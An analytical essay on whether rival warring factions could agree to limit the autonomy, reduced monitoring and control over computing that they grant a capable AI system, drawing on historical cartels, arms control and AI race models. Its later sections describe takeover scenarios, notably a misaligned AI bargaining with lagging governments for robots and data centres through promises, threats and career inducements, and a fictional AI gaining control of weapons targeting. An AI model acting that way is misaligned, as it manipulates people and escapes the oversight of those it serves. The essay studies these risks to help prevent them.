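# Agreements between warring rivals to limit what they offer AI systems

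## What the rivals would agree to withhold

Two enemies who both want a third party's help can bid against each other for it, or they can agree to limit what either will offer. Athens and Sparta agreed to such a limit in the spring of 423 BC, when they made a one-year truce in which neither would receive the other's deserters, "whether freemen or slaves", as Thucydides records in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated 1919). Two hostile factions today (states, alliances or the sides in a civil war) may each want help from the same capable AI system, which neither trusts. Each could win more of that help by giving the system more freedom or less supervision, at some risk to both. Could they agree to limit these offers, and could the AI break the agreement by tempting one of them?

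In the Greek case, both sides had good reason to take deserters in, since a runaway brought labour and local knowledge and deprived the enemy of both. After the Athenians seized Pylos, in Spartan territory, the Helots (the serfs on whom Sparta depended) began to desert. Thucydides reports that fear of a wider revolt led the Spartans to send envoy after envoy to Athens. The Athenians were worried about Brasidas, a Spartan general who was bringing their allies over to revolt. Both sides could see the use of a truce without trusting each other much. According to Thucydides, the Athenians hoped it would stop Brasidas and give them time to prepare, while the Spartans chiefly wanted their captured soldiers back.

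The restraint did not last. The peace treaty of 421 BC contained no similar clause, and once the fighting resumed both sides went back to encouraging the enemy's slaves to run, as the historian Vujčić recounts in *Mass Flights of Slaves in Thucydides’ History of the Peloponnesian War*. By Thucydides' count, more than twenty thousand fled to the fort that the Spartans built at Decelea, near Athens, in 413 BC. The Athenians did the same on the island of Chios, where they freed and armed the runaways and let them loose on their former masters' estates. Deserters could not count on the offer that had drawn them, since the Spartans sold those who came to them on the slave market at Thebes.

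Merriam-Webster traces the word "cartel" from a letter of defiance, to a written agreement between warring nations on matters such as prisoners, to the modern combination of businesses. Union and Confederate generals signed a cartel of the second kind on 22 July 1862, during the American Civil War. The Dix-Hill Cartel, reprinted in Levie's *Documents on Prisoners of War*, set a scale of exchange under which a general commanding in chief was worth sixty privates and an army captain six. Each side was to appoint two agents and supply lists of the men it released, and releases were to continue despite any misunderstanding over a clause. Neither side fully complied. The agreement suited both sides when they signed it, but Levie notes that full compliance would have benefited the Union early in the war and the Confederacy later.

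Prussia and Saxony, which were not at war with each other, came closer to the Greek clause in 1718, when they signed a cartel to return each other's deserters. By the Prussian king's account, the Saxons stopped handing men back and eventually renounced the arrangement. In August 1726 he resumed bidding for Saxon deserters, ordering that they be allowed to pass freely and that any who volunteered for his regiments get a good enlistment bounty.

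### Three concessions, and who bears the risk

In the modern case, the third party is an AI system whose help could change who wins, for instance by planning operations or breaking into enemy networks. A *concession* is autonomy or relaxed oversight that a faction grants in return for that help. The faction and the system don't need to negotiate. A system that has to wait for an officer's approval is less useful in a fast war than one that can act at once, so a faction can get more help by removing the approval requirement.

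The plainest concession to withhold from AI systems is permission to act without human approval. An officer who has to confirm each strike or intrusion can still catch a wrong target or a misread radar track. Without that officer, the mistaken attack goes ahead. The rival suffers the attack, and the side that gave permission suffers the reprisal for something that none of its commanders chose to do. Ceasefires also become harder to keep, because the people who sign them no longer decide each act that could break them.

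A faction might instead monitor the AI less. It could keep fewer logs, stop reviewing the AI's reasoning, or let copies of it communicate over channels that no human reads. The faction would then have fewer chances to notice that the AI is working badly or pursuing its own goals. This also puts the rival at risk, because the rival has no good way to check on an AI inside its enemy's headquarters and depends on the enemy's supervisors to do it.

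Giving an AI control over its own computing resources is the hardest concession to take back. A faction can stop an AI that runs on the faction's machines by cutting the power. If the faction hands over data centres, the money to run them and authority over who may enter, it loses that option, and the AI can also run more copies of itself. A faction that has relaxed approvals and monitoring can restore them while it still holds the machines, but if it has given the machines away, it may have to fight to get them back. The grant also endangers the rival, because the AI could keep these resources after the war, and whichever side won would then face a power that neither faction controls.

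Only the faction that grants one of these concessions gets the advantage, but both factions bear the danger. This makes an agreement to withhold such concessions attractive but hard to keep.

### Rings, cartels and caps

Economists have studied the commercial version of this problem for decades, and their terms apply here. The factions are buyers, the AI is the seller, and concessions are the price. A *buyers' cartel* is an agreement among buyers to hold down what they pay. One of the earliest known prosecutions of such a cartel comes from ancient Athens, where grain merchants were accused of agreeing on the highest price they would offer, according to May and Lee's *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (2022), a background paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

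Employers form a buyers' cartel when they agree not to hire or solicit each other's staff, which is called a no-poach agreement. In June 2025 the European Commission fined two food delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, a total of 329 million euros over a cartel that included a no-poach agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement covered managers at first and later all staff except delivery drivers. The Athenian and Spartan promise about deserters had much the same form.

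A *bidding ring* is a cartel of bidders who agree not to compete so that the seller receives less. May and Lee describe a property investment group in Auckland whose members kept pursuing the same houses. The group agreed that the first member to tag a house on its social media page had priority and the others would stay out. Some rings also compensate the members who hold back. McAfee and McMillan, in *Bidding Rings* (1992), call a ring weak if its members cannot make such side payments, and strong if they can both make them and keep newcomers out.

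The warring factions' equivalent of the ring's agreed price is a *cap*, an upper limit on the concessions that any faction will grant, whether agreed or merely understood. The cap can be above zero. For example, the two sides might let their AI systems choose targets for electronic jamming but still require a human to approve every missile. *Defection* means granting a concession above the cap while the rival stays within it.

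A cap would work by weakening the AI's alternatives. As May and Lee point out, sellers with few other buyers have little bargaining power. An AI that withholds its help from one faction can credibly threaten to help the other only if the other might offer more, and a cap that both factions keep to removes that threat. But if either faction is willing to offer slightly more than the cap, the AI regains its leverage over both.

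In one respect, the comparison with commerce makes the factions' chances look better than they are. A company that breaks a ring and overpays for a house pays the extra itself, but a faction that breaks a cap imposes part of the risk on its enemy, which never accepted it, and people at war rarely try to spare each other harm. On the other hand, the factions have more than money to save, because a cap could also protect them from a shared disaster, which no ordinary bidding ring does.

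Agreements to hold back can be explicit or tacit. The Dix-Hill Cartel was explicit, with articles, signatures and agents to carry it out. Tacit agreement needs no communication, according to Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission. Each firm holds back because it expects the others to retaliate if it does not. This works only if a cheat would lose more from retaliation than it gained by cheating, and if retaliating is in the others' own interest. These conditions also matter for an explicit agreement between enemies, because no court would enforce it.

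Two bidders in Germany's 1999 radio spectrum auction came close to a purely tacit deal. The rules required each new bid on a block to beat the last by at least 10 percent. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Its only serious competitor, T-Mobil, noticed that 18.18 plus 10 percent is almost exactly 20. The economist Klemperer (2002) recounts that one of T-Mobil's managers denied any agreement but said the company had read the opening bids as an offer. T-Mobil could take the first five blocks at 20 million, leave the other five alone, and expect Mannesmann to do likewise.

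*Tacit restraint* between warring factions would work the same way, with each withholding concessions because it expects the other to. Both would have to recognise the same limit without discussing it. A clear limit such as "no AI controls its own data centres" might work. If the limit were "somewhat less monitoring than before", the two sides could draw it in different places, and each could honestly believe that the other had crossed it. Each bidder in Germany could also see exactly what the other had offered, which warring factions may not be able to do.

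### The payoff table

To see the temptation to defect, suppose the contest is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and each side starts with an even chance of winning. If only one faction grants a concession, the AI's help raises that faction's chance of winning to 0.8, but the grant also carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both factions grant concessions, the help cancels out and the odds return to even, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 25 percent.

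When neither faction grants, each can expect 0.5 × 100 = 50. A lone grantor can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, since it has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if none occurs, an 80 percent chance of victory. Its rival can expect 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18. When both grant, each can expect 0.75 × 0.5 × 100 = 37.5. In the table, faction A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B withholds | B grants |
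|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **A grants** | 72, 18 | 37.5, 37.5 |

If B withholds, A gets 72 by granting and 50 by withholding. If B grants, A gets 37.5 by granting and 18 by withholding. Granting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both grant and get 37.5 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had withheld. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A cap is an attempt to keep both factions at 50. Taking turns granting would be worse for them, because each would alternate between 72 and 18 and average 45.

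These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the odds and a real war has more than two outcomes. But the dilemma does not depend on the exact figures. With the two risks as above, it persists as long as a lone grantor's chance of winning exceeds about 58 percent, so the AI's help need not be close to decisive. If the help raises that chance to 80 percent, a government is better off being the only grantor until the risk from that single grant reaches 37.5 percent, so on this arithmetic it could believe it was running a one in three chance of ruin and still prefer to grant.

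The most questionable assumption is that catastrophe is no worse than defeat, since both score zero. Suppose each side instead counts catastrophe as a loss of 100. The payoffs become 62 for a lone grantor, 8 for its rival and 12.5 each if both grant, but remain 50 each if neither does. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a harsher one, because the factions now lose far more by failing to cooperate. A faction stops wanting to be the first to grant only if each side counts the catastrophe as a loss of more than 220. The table also leaves out everyone who belongs to neither faction and would share in the disaster. It also describes a single choice. Factions that face the same choice repeatedly can punish a defection, which may change which option is better for them.

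Some people expect the rivals to outbid each other because they think neither will risk being the side left with 18. Others believe that enemies can negotiate a limit and keep to it, as they have sometimes done with weapons. A third group thinks a treaty is unnecessary because a faction afraid of losing control of its own AI will hold back out of self-interest. Still others reject withholding altogether and argue that people should offer AI systems terms that give them a reason to cooperate.

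## The view that rivals will outbid each other

People who expect the factions to outbid each other can draw on the economist George Stigler's work on price-fixing. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he asked why some agreements between competing firms last while others collapse. He took it as well established that a firm that can break an agreement secretly will earn more by doing so. Members therefore have to enforce any agreement worth breaking, mostly by finding out who has cheated. Once the others know about a secret discount, they can match it, and the cheat's advantage disappears. If they find out slowly or only some of the time, Stigler argued, they have to set prices close to the competitive level so that cheating gains little.

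The factions have the same incentive to cheat as Stigler's firms, though they are buyers who might secretly raise their offers rather than sellers who secretly cut their prices. A faction could announce that an officer approves every strike and secretly let the AI fire before approval. If neither side can check on the other, Stigler's reasoning suggests that a cap would last only if it forbade little that either side wanted to grant.

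The factions would also find it hard to detect each other's secret offers. Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one secret discount, it has a 63 percent chance of hearing about at least one when a firm gives 100 of them, and is nearly certain to when the firm gives 1,000. He concluded that firms can often collude against many small customers but not against large ones. A faction that deals with a single AI has only one offer to hide. The AI also has a reason to keep the offer secret, since a seller may withdraw a discount if the customer reveals it.

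A party can also cheat by keeping to the agreed term and changing another. A faction might keep its rule that an officer must approve each strike but give the officer only five seconds to decide. Stigler thought that firms would detect cheating mostly by its results, when a rival won business it should not have won. In a war, the equivalent would be an enemy that suddenly fought better, which could have many other causes. But Stigler also warned that the historical record exaggerates how often secret agreements fail, because successful ones are less likely to be discovered.

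### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal statement of the problem for AI. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, so a winning team that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

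A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a number that measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The payoff table in the previous section assumed an enmity of 1, since it scored both defeat and disaster as 0. Some teams might hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but Armstrong and his coauthors left that case aside.

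When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(enmity × n), or on complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Suppose there are two teams, and enmity and μ both equal 1, so each team's safety level is 0.5. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, because the winner's AI avoids disaster only half the time, so the higher chance of winning gains it 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which loses it 0.005. Neither team can therefore gain by changing its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. That chance rises to 80 percent with five such teams and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

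Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous in most of these cases. In the two-team example, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is and takes only as much care as its lead allows. This complicates the design of a cap, because inspectors who check what an enemy has granted its AI may also learn how strong that AI is. However, the model covers only knowledge of capability, and its teams cannot check each other's precautions and respond, as inspections would be meant to let them do.

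The teams in the model also choose only once and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that groups that trust each other more might agree to take more care than they otherwise would in a race. Their result therefore shows how strong the pressure on a cap would be, but it doesn't show that every cap must fail.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the argument to competing states. In their model, each state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability times a positive "rivalry coefficient". Work on alignment (making an AI's goals match its owners' intentions) slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses to do this work falls behind if its rival continues, so both cut alignment to the lowest level they will tolerate. Catalini and his coauthors call this a prisoner's dilemma and say it locks the world into a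 high-risk outcome.

This version reaches its result more easily than the 2013 model because its formula for a state's security has no term for catastrophe. A state that cared only about that formula would cut alignment even without a rival, since alignment lowers its own capability. Catalini and his coauthors defend this omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a prospective one. That may describe how some governments think, but the model leaves out the fear of catastrophe that would make a faction want a cap.

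Models that include a shared catastrophe differ on whether it restrains anyone. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, because each expects to suffer it whoever goes first, so it doesn't affect their decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. As summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that low risk sustains perpetual racing, while high risk rules it out, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

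Whether rivals will outbid each other depends largely on whether a faction's own restraint makes it safer. If the enemy is about to grant its AI control of its own data centres, and that alone would bring on the disaster, a faction gains no safety by refusing to do the same. If each grant adds to the danger, as in the payoff table, refusing reduces the danger, although in that table it did not reduce it enough.

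### The losing faction's calculation

The case for outbidding is stronger when one side is losing than when both have equal prospects, as assumed so far. Suppose a faction has a 20 percent chance of winning, and a concession to the AI would raise this to 50 percent if no catastrophe occurs. With victory again worth 100 and both defeat and catastrophe worth nothing, the faction's expected payoff is 20 if it withholds the concession. If it grants the concession at a risk r of catastrophe, its expected payoff is (1 − r) × 50, which is more than 20 for any risk below 60 percent.

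A faction generally gains by granting more until the risk reaches 1 minus the ratio of its old chance of winning to its new one. As the previous section showed, the limit is 37.5 percent for a side that could go from an even chance to 80 percent. For a side that could go from 80 percent to 90, it is only 11 percent. The weaker faction therefore has reason to accept risks that its enemy would think insane. If granting more would raise its chance from 20 percent to 50, then at a risk of 59 percent it still improves its overall prospects from 20 percent to 20.5, and it cuts its enemy's from 80 to 20.5.

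The leading faction would have good reason to compensate its enemy for holding back. At a risk of 30 percent, for example, the losing side gains 15 from the concession and the leader loses 45, so compensation worth between 15 and 45 would leave both better off. A commercial ring whose members can compensate each other might make that deal. But money or territory given to an enemy during a war can help it fight, and the leader would have to trust the enemy to keep its promise afterwards.

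A cap would also have to hold as the balance of the war shifts. Two evenly matched sides might sign one sincerely, but a year later one of them could be facing defeat. The prisoner exchange of 1862, which favoured different sides at different stages of the war, had a milder form of this problem. A faction that expects to lose soon also has less reason to fear retaliation, because it may no longer exist when the retaliation comes.

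The 60 percent figure depends heavily on how the losing faction values catastrophe. If it counts catastrophe as a loss of 100 instead of zero, the limit drops to 20 percent. A population that could survive defeat might well value catastrophe this way, but its leaders make the decision, and they might not if they expect defeat to end in their own trial or execution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

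Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that unsafe choices can come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. The participants bore the risk of their own choices, whereas a faction would pass part of it on to its enemy, which should make the unsafe choice more tempting. But a faction would also be risking a country, which might make it more cautious than the participants were.

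### What an AI could offer those who lag

In a 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, discussed how an AI might exploit this weakness. Shulman imagined a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals at odds with its makers', bargaining directly with governments. Countries behind in the AI race might give a lot for the most advanced capabilities. The AI could offer them technology and the power to catch up, and ask in return for workers and physical infrastructure to build robots or data centres under its control. Of the concessions discussed here, this would be the hardest to take back.

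Shulman accepted that such governments would have trouble trusting the AI. He suggested that it could give them some things whose benefits they could check at once. It could also point out that if they refused, the leading powers would press ahead anyway, or another government or organisation might accept the deal. This last argument appeals to the losing faction's fear, because a government that believes the argument will see no advantage in refusing.

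Patel objected that he could not think of a government stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. He hoped that even China or Russia would refuse, and thought the AI might have to pose as a human group that wanted to rent servers. Shulman replied that "one might hope that," but he thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it never chose the officials who governed it, that it had no basic hostility to people, and that treating its partners well afterwards would require little sacrifice. It could make threats as well as promises, and it might negotiate far better than any human politician. Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local enemies of the Aztecs made up most of the force that overthrew them, and the Spanish gradually subjugated those allies too.

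The Mexican case is an answer to part of Patel's objection, since the allies were not obviously stupid. They knew their enemy but could not foresee the newcomer's plans. But a government today would have more warning than they did, because it could read this argument and would know that the AI was asking for the means to become independent.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an AI called Agent-4 makes offers of this kind to political leaders in several dozen countries. Agent-4 concedes that they are right not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, because the Americans are close to building an AI that would let them dominate everyone. Governments that host Agent-4 could watch everything it did and switch it off. It tells the leaders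 that they are free to decline, but that the countries that accept will quickly leave them behind. It also mentions to leaders who might be interested that it could help their own political careers.

The United States responds by threatening trade restrictions and the expulsion of diplomats for any government that hosts Agent-4. It also sets aside 15 percent of the country's AI computing power for governments that join its side and let American auditors inspect their large data centres, and it offers them access to its best model. Its closest allies get limited votes on the committee that oversees the American AI. These allies and a number of other countries accept. More than a dozen others, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. As tension rises later in the scenario, many governments put Agent-4 in charge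 of targeting for drones and cruise missiles.

The scenario is fiction, so it can show how an offer might work but not how likely anyone is to accept it. Its most useful detail may be the gradual move from minor tasks to weapons, since a government could take each step without ever deciding to hand over its army. The American response resembles the compensation that a bidding ring pays members who hold back, although it is offered to countries that are mostly not at war with the United States. Those that refuse do so largely because accepting would make them dependent on the United States, and enemies would have even more reason to refuse payments from each other.

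### The agreement not to arm China's factions

Rival powers have tried before to stop competing for the favour of armed groups that none of them controlled. After 1916, regional commanders known as warlords fought over China. They made few weapons of their own, so they depended on foreign suppliers. *L'exportation française d'armes en Chine et Tchang Tso-Lin, 1919-1928* (Pšenka, 2011) describes how Japan supported some of them with loans and arms and expected considerable favours in return. On 5 May 1919, Britain, the United States, France, Japan, Spain, Portugal, Brazil and the anti-Bolshevik government of Russia agreed to stop their citizens from supplying arms to China, partly to restrain Japan. The Netherlands, Denmark, Belgium and Italy soon joined them. The ban was to last until China had a government whose authority the whole country recognised.

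Germany, Czechoslovakia, Norway and Soviet Russia never joined the embargo, and according to a British government paper they exported arms to China freely. In a British parliamentary debate, a member cited official Chinese figures that put China's arms imports in 1925 at about 7.2 million haikwan taels, a customs unit of silver (Hansard, 1927). More than half came from Germany, which sold five times as much as it had the year before. According to a 1926 American telegram in State Department records, the embargo made weapons only "a trifle more difficult and expensive to obtain".

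France signed the agreement and then broke it. Zhang Zuolin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, wanted tanks and aircraft that did not come from Japan, and French diplomats wanted influence and contracts in his territory. Pšenka quotes an unsigned note of May 1923 from the French foreign ministry's files, according to which such orders were more profitable because the embargo kept other countries out. This illustrates Stigler's point, since the other signatories' restraint increased the reward for cheating. By September 1925 France had shipped 32 Renault tanks to Manchuria, and it seems to have hidden the sale from the British.

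France sold aircraft more openly, describing them as commercial and delivering them without guns. When Britain threatened in 1924 to seize them at Hong Kong, France ordered its navy to prevent any seizure, and the British gave way. Zhang had more than 150 French aircraft by September 1925.

Yet the agreement had some effect on France. That August, the French asked Britain to support an exception so that Zhang could buy artillery, including 400 light guns. Britain refused, and Pšenka found no record of further French arms deliveries to Zhang apart from aircraft. Pšenka thinks fear of exposure and of a quarrel with Britain was among the strongest reasons for France's relative restraint.

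Officially, the embargo ended because it had served its purpose, but the diplomatic record suggests a less orderly end. A minister told Parliament, in Hansard's *Arms Embargo Agreement*, that the powers cancelled it on 26 April 1929 because nearly all of them had by then recognised the Nationalist government. *The Minister in China (MacMurray) to the Secretary of State* reports that the Nationalists had urgently asked Britain to lift the ban because civil war had resumed. At a meeting on 1 April, MacMurray, the American minister, told the British and Japanese envoys that the United States might act alone, and they replied that the other powers would then have little choice but to follow. Two weeks later, he reported that Britain would withdraw if the others did not agree within a week of being told, and he proposed that the United States reserve the same right.

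The embargo supports the outbidding view because a signatory cheated when the reward was high enough, and because near the end the British and Japanese envoys thought that if one major power left, the rest would have to follow. But much of the trouble came from countries that had never signed. In Hansard (1928), the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, blamed them for most of the agreement's weakness. Two warring factions would have this problem only if the AI could also turn to another customer, such as a neutral state. The powers were also at peace with each other and risked much less than the factions would, so cheating was less dangerous to them, but they also had less reason to hold the agreement together.

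### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 tested whether AI companies would keep similar limits when a powerful customer wanted more. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US Defense Department but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses and argued that a supplier should not set limits on military operations beyond those in the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly on 26 February that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk,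 a label that threatened its business with defence contractors.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, and the company said its contract protected them. But the contract allowed all lawful purposes, and the wording OpenAI published ruled out independent control of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. A few days later, after criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

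Anthropic went to court in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a supply-chain designation made under a separate law while it considered the case.

In this dispute the buyer tempted rival sellers, whereas in a war the AI would be a seller tempting rival buyers. In both cases, having an alternative is an advantage. The department could do without Anthropic because another company was ready to sign, and an AI could likewise do without one faction's agreement if the other was willing to grant more. Stigler's point about large customers also applies, since a single contract with the department was worth winning even if it meant a public argument.

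Other parts of the comparison carry over less well. The companies had stated similar limits but had never promised each other to keep them, so OpenAI broke no agreement. People also disagree about how much OpenAI gave up. The government could punish the company that refused, while an AI that can only withhold its help could not punish a faction. Anthropic accepted the punishment and kept its limits, so competitors do not always give way. But the department still got a supplier on broader terms, and an AI refused by one faction could still get its concession from the other.

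## The view that enemies can hold to a negotiated limit

Arms controllers think enemies can make agreements worth keeping, even though rivals are tempted to cheat. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin made the classic case in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence or reduce the cost of preparing for it. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate without trusting each other or settling their disputes, because neither wanted a nuclear war to begin through panic or error.

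Schelling and Halperin's main example was surprise attack. If whoever strikes first can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each side has a reason to strike early and knows that its enemy does too. A false alarm could then start a war that neither government wanted. Missiles that can survive an attack remove much of this pressure, so Americans could be safer when Soviet missiles were harder to destroy. They thought enemies could also cooperate through tacit restraint, without a treaty.

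The factions in the payoff table share this interest, but each is still tempted to grant concessions alone. An arms controller would try to reduce that temptation by limiting only what each side can check and making sure each can respond before the other gains from cheating.

### The missile limits of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two sites against missile attack, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, for five years. That left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with about 1,700.

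The Americans accepted a lower limit on launchers because the Soviets were adding launchers every year, while the United States had stopped adding them and was fitting several warheads to each missile, which the agreement allowed. Soviet leaders wanted recognition as equals and an end to an American missile defence programme that they expected to have trouble matching. Both governments also saw that if either built a defence, the other would build more missiles to get through it.

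Each side used its own satellites to check on the other. Satellite photographs showed missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried, which helps explain why the negotiators limited launchers. Both sides went on adding warheads through the 1970s.

In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief for the Quincy Institute think tank, Petrovics (2026) describes such agreements as narrow in scope but strong on verification. The superpowers reached many of them despite intense distrust. Two weeks before the Moscow summit, for example, Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

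The 1972 agreements limited what each superpower built for itself, whereas the warring factions would have to limit what they gave to a third party. The superpowers faced that problem with nuclear technology and at first handled it badly.

### India and the nuclear suppliers

In the 1950s, the superpowers competed to provide nuclear help. In December 1953, President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. According to *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), Soviet attempts to shame the United States had prompted the programme, and the Americans hoped it would keep their client states loyal and attract new ones. The Soviet Union then tried to outdo them with its own programme.

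India benefited greatly from this competition, as Gheorghe showed in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's atomic energy commission, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny having reached an agreement there. After the Soviet leaders visited India that November and proposed nuclear cooperation, the Indians told the Americans about the benefits the Soviets could provide. American firms later built India's first nuclear power stations and helped it set up its first plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. India produced plutonium in 1964 and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

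India also played Western allies off against each other. It let other governments know that it was discussing a reactor with France, and the British worried about falling behind. In 1955, Britain gave India the designs for a better reactor than the French one, on terms that gave India more control over it.

Suppliers competed on oversight as well as on price and quality, so a government that insisted on strict rules about how a buyer used its technology could lose the contract to one that didn't. India refused to put its imported facilities under international safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons, and instead made separate arrangements with each supplier. An AI might seek similar terms from the factions. Gheorghe adds that a buyer can benefit from competition without openly starting a bidding war, because every supplier knows the buyer could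 go elsewhere. An AI could likewise benefit without threatening to change sides.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. Under the treaty, nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them build their own. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

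Some scholars see the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as a grand bargain that most countries accepted willingly, and others as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both. A few states will seek the bomb unless the superpowers work together to coerce them. But coercion is so demanding that the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

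The two political scientists call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted against the interests of particular states. Working together let them share the burden of enforcement. It also kept either from exploiting the other. Without the understanding, Moscow might have offered its friendship to an ally that Washington had punished for seeking a bomb.

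According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for such a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each expected to gain from letting selected clients acquire nuclear weapons. Their experience with France and China changed this. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China, whose nuclear programme had received Soviet help, quarrelled with Moscow and tested its own bomb in 1964. Both superpowers came to see nuclear-armed allies as harder to manage, which made them more willing to put resources into enforcement.

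Coe and Vaynman found evidence that the superpowers colluded during the treaty negotiations and afterward. The superpowers pressed other countries to accept the treaty, cooperated when they suspected a country of working on a bomb, and avoided giving such countries help or reassurance. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, which supported their model's predictions. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. The superpowers' reactions to holdouts are a better test of the agreement than their signatures, because a superpower could have signed and then quietly protected any client that stayed out.

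Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, modelled what it would take to get other states to join the regime. In his model, two neighbours are rivals with intensity z, and a bomb costs c to build. If only one builds it, that state gets z − c and its neighbour gets −z. If both build it, each gets −c, and if neither does, each gets 0. Ignoring the possibility that a state joins and then cheats, a state will give up the bomb if its reward for joining, a, plus the penalty for staying out, d, is at least z − c. If z is 5 and c is 2, for example, the reward and penalty must add up to at least 3.

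States with mild rivalries could therefore join on the treaty's standard terms, while others needed something extra, such as a promise of military protection. The superpowers left out states that would have demanded too much in return for joining, and sometimes punished them. But Verdier's model treats the nuclear powers as a single player, so it assumes the cooperation between enemies that Coe and Vaynman set out to explain.

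The factions would have an easier task than the superpowers in one respect. A determined country could build a bomb without anyone's permission, so the superpowers had to persuade or coerce it not to. An AI that can't seize control by itself can fire a faction's missiles only if the faction lets it, so the factions need only each other's agreement.

### The suppliers' cartel

The NPT did not stop India, which had refused to join, from testing a nuclear device in 1974. The superpowers then brought the main nuclear exporters into a cartel, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agreed in January 1976 not to sell plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to countries that lacked them, apart from exceptional cases under close inspection.

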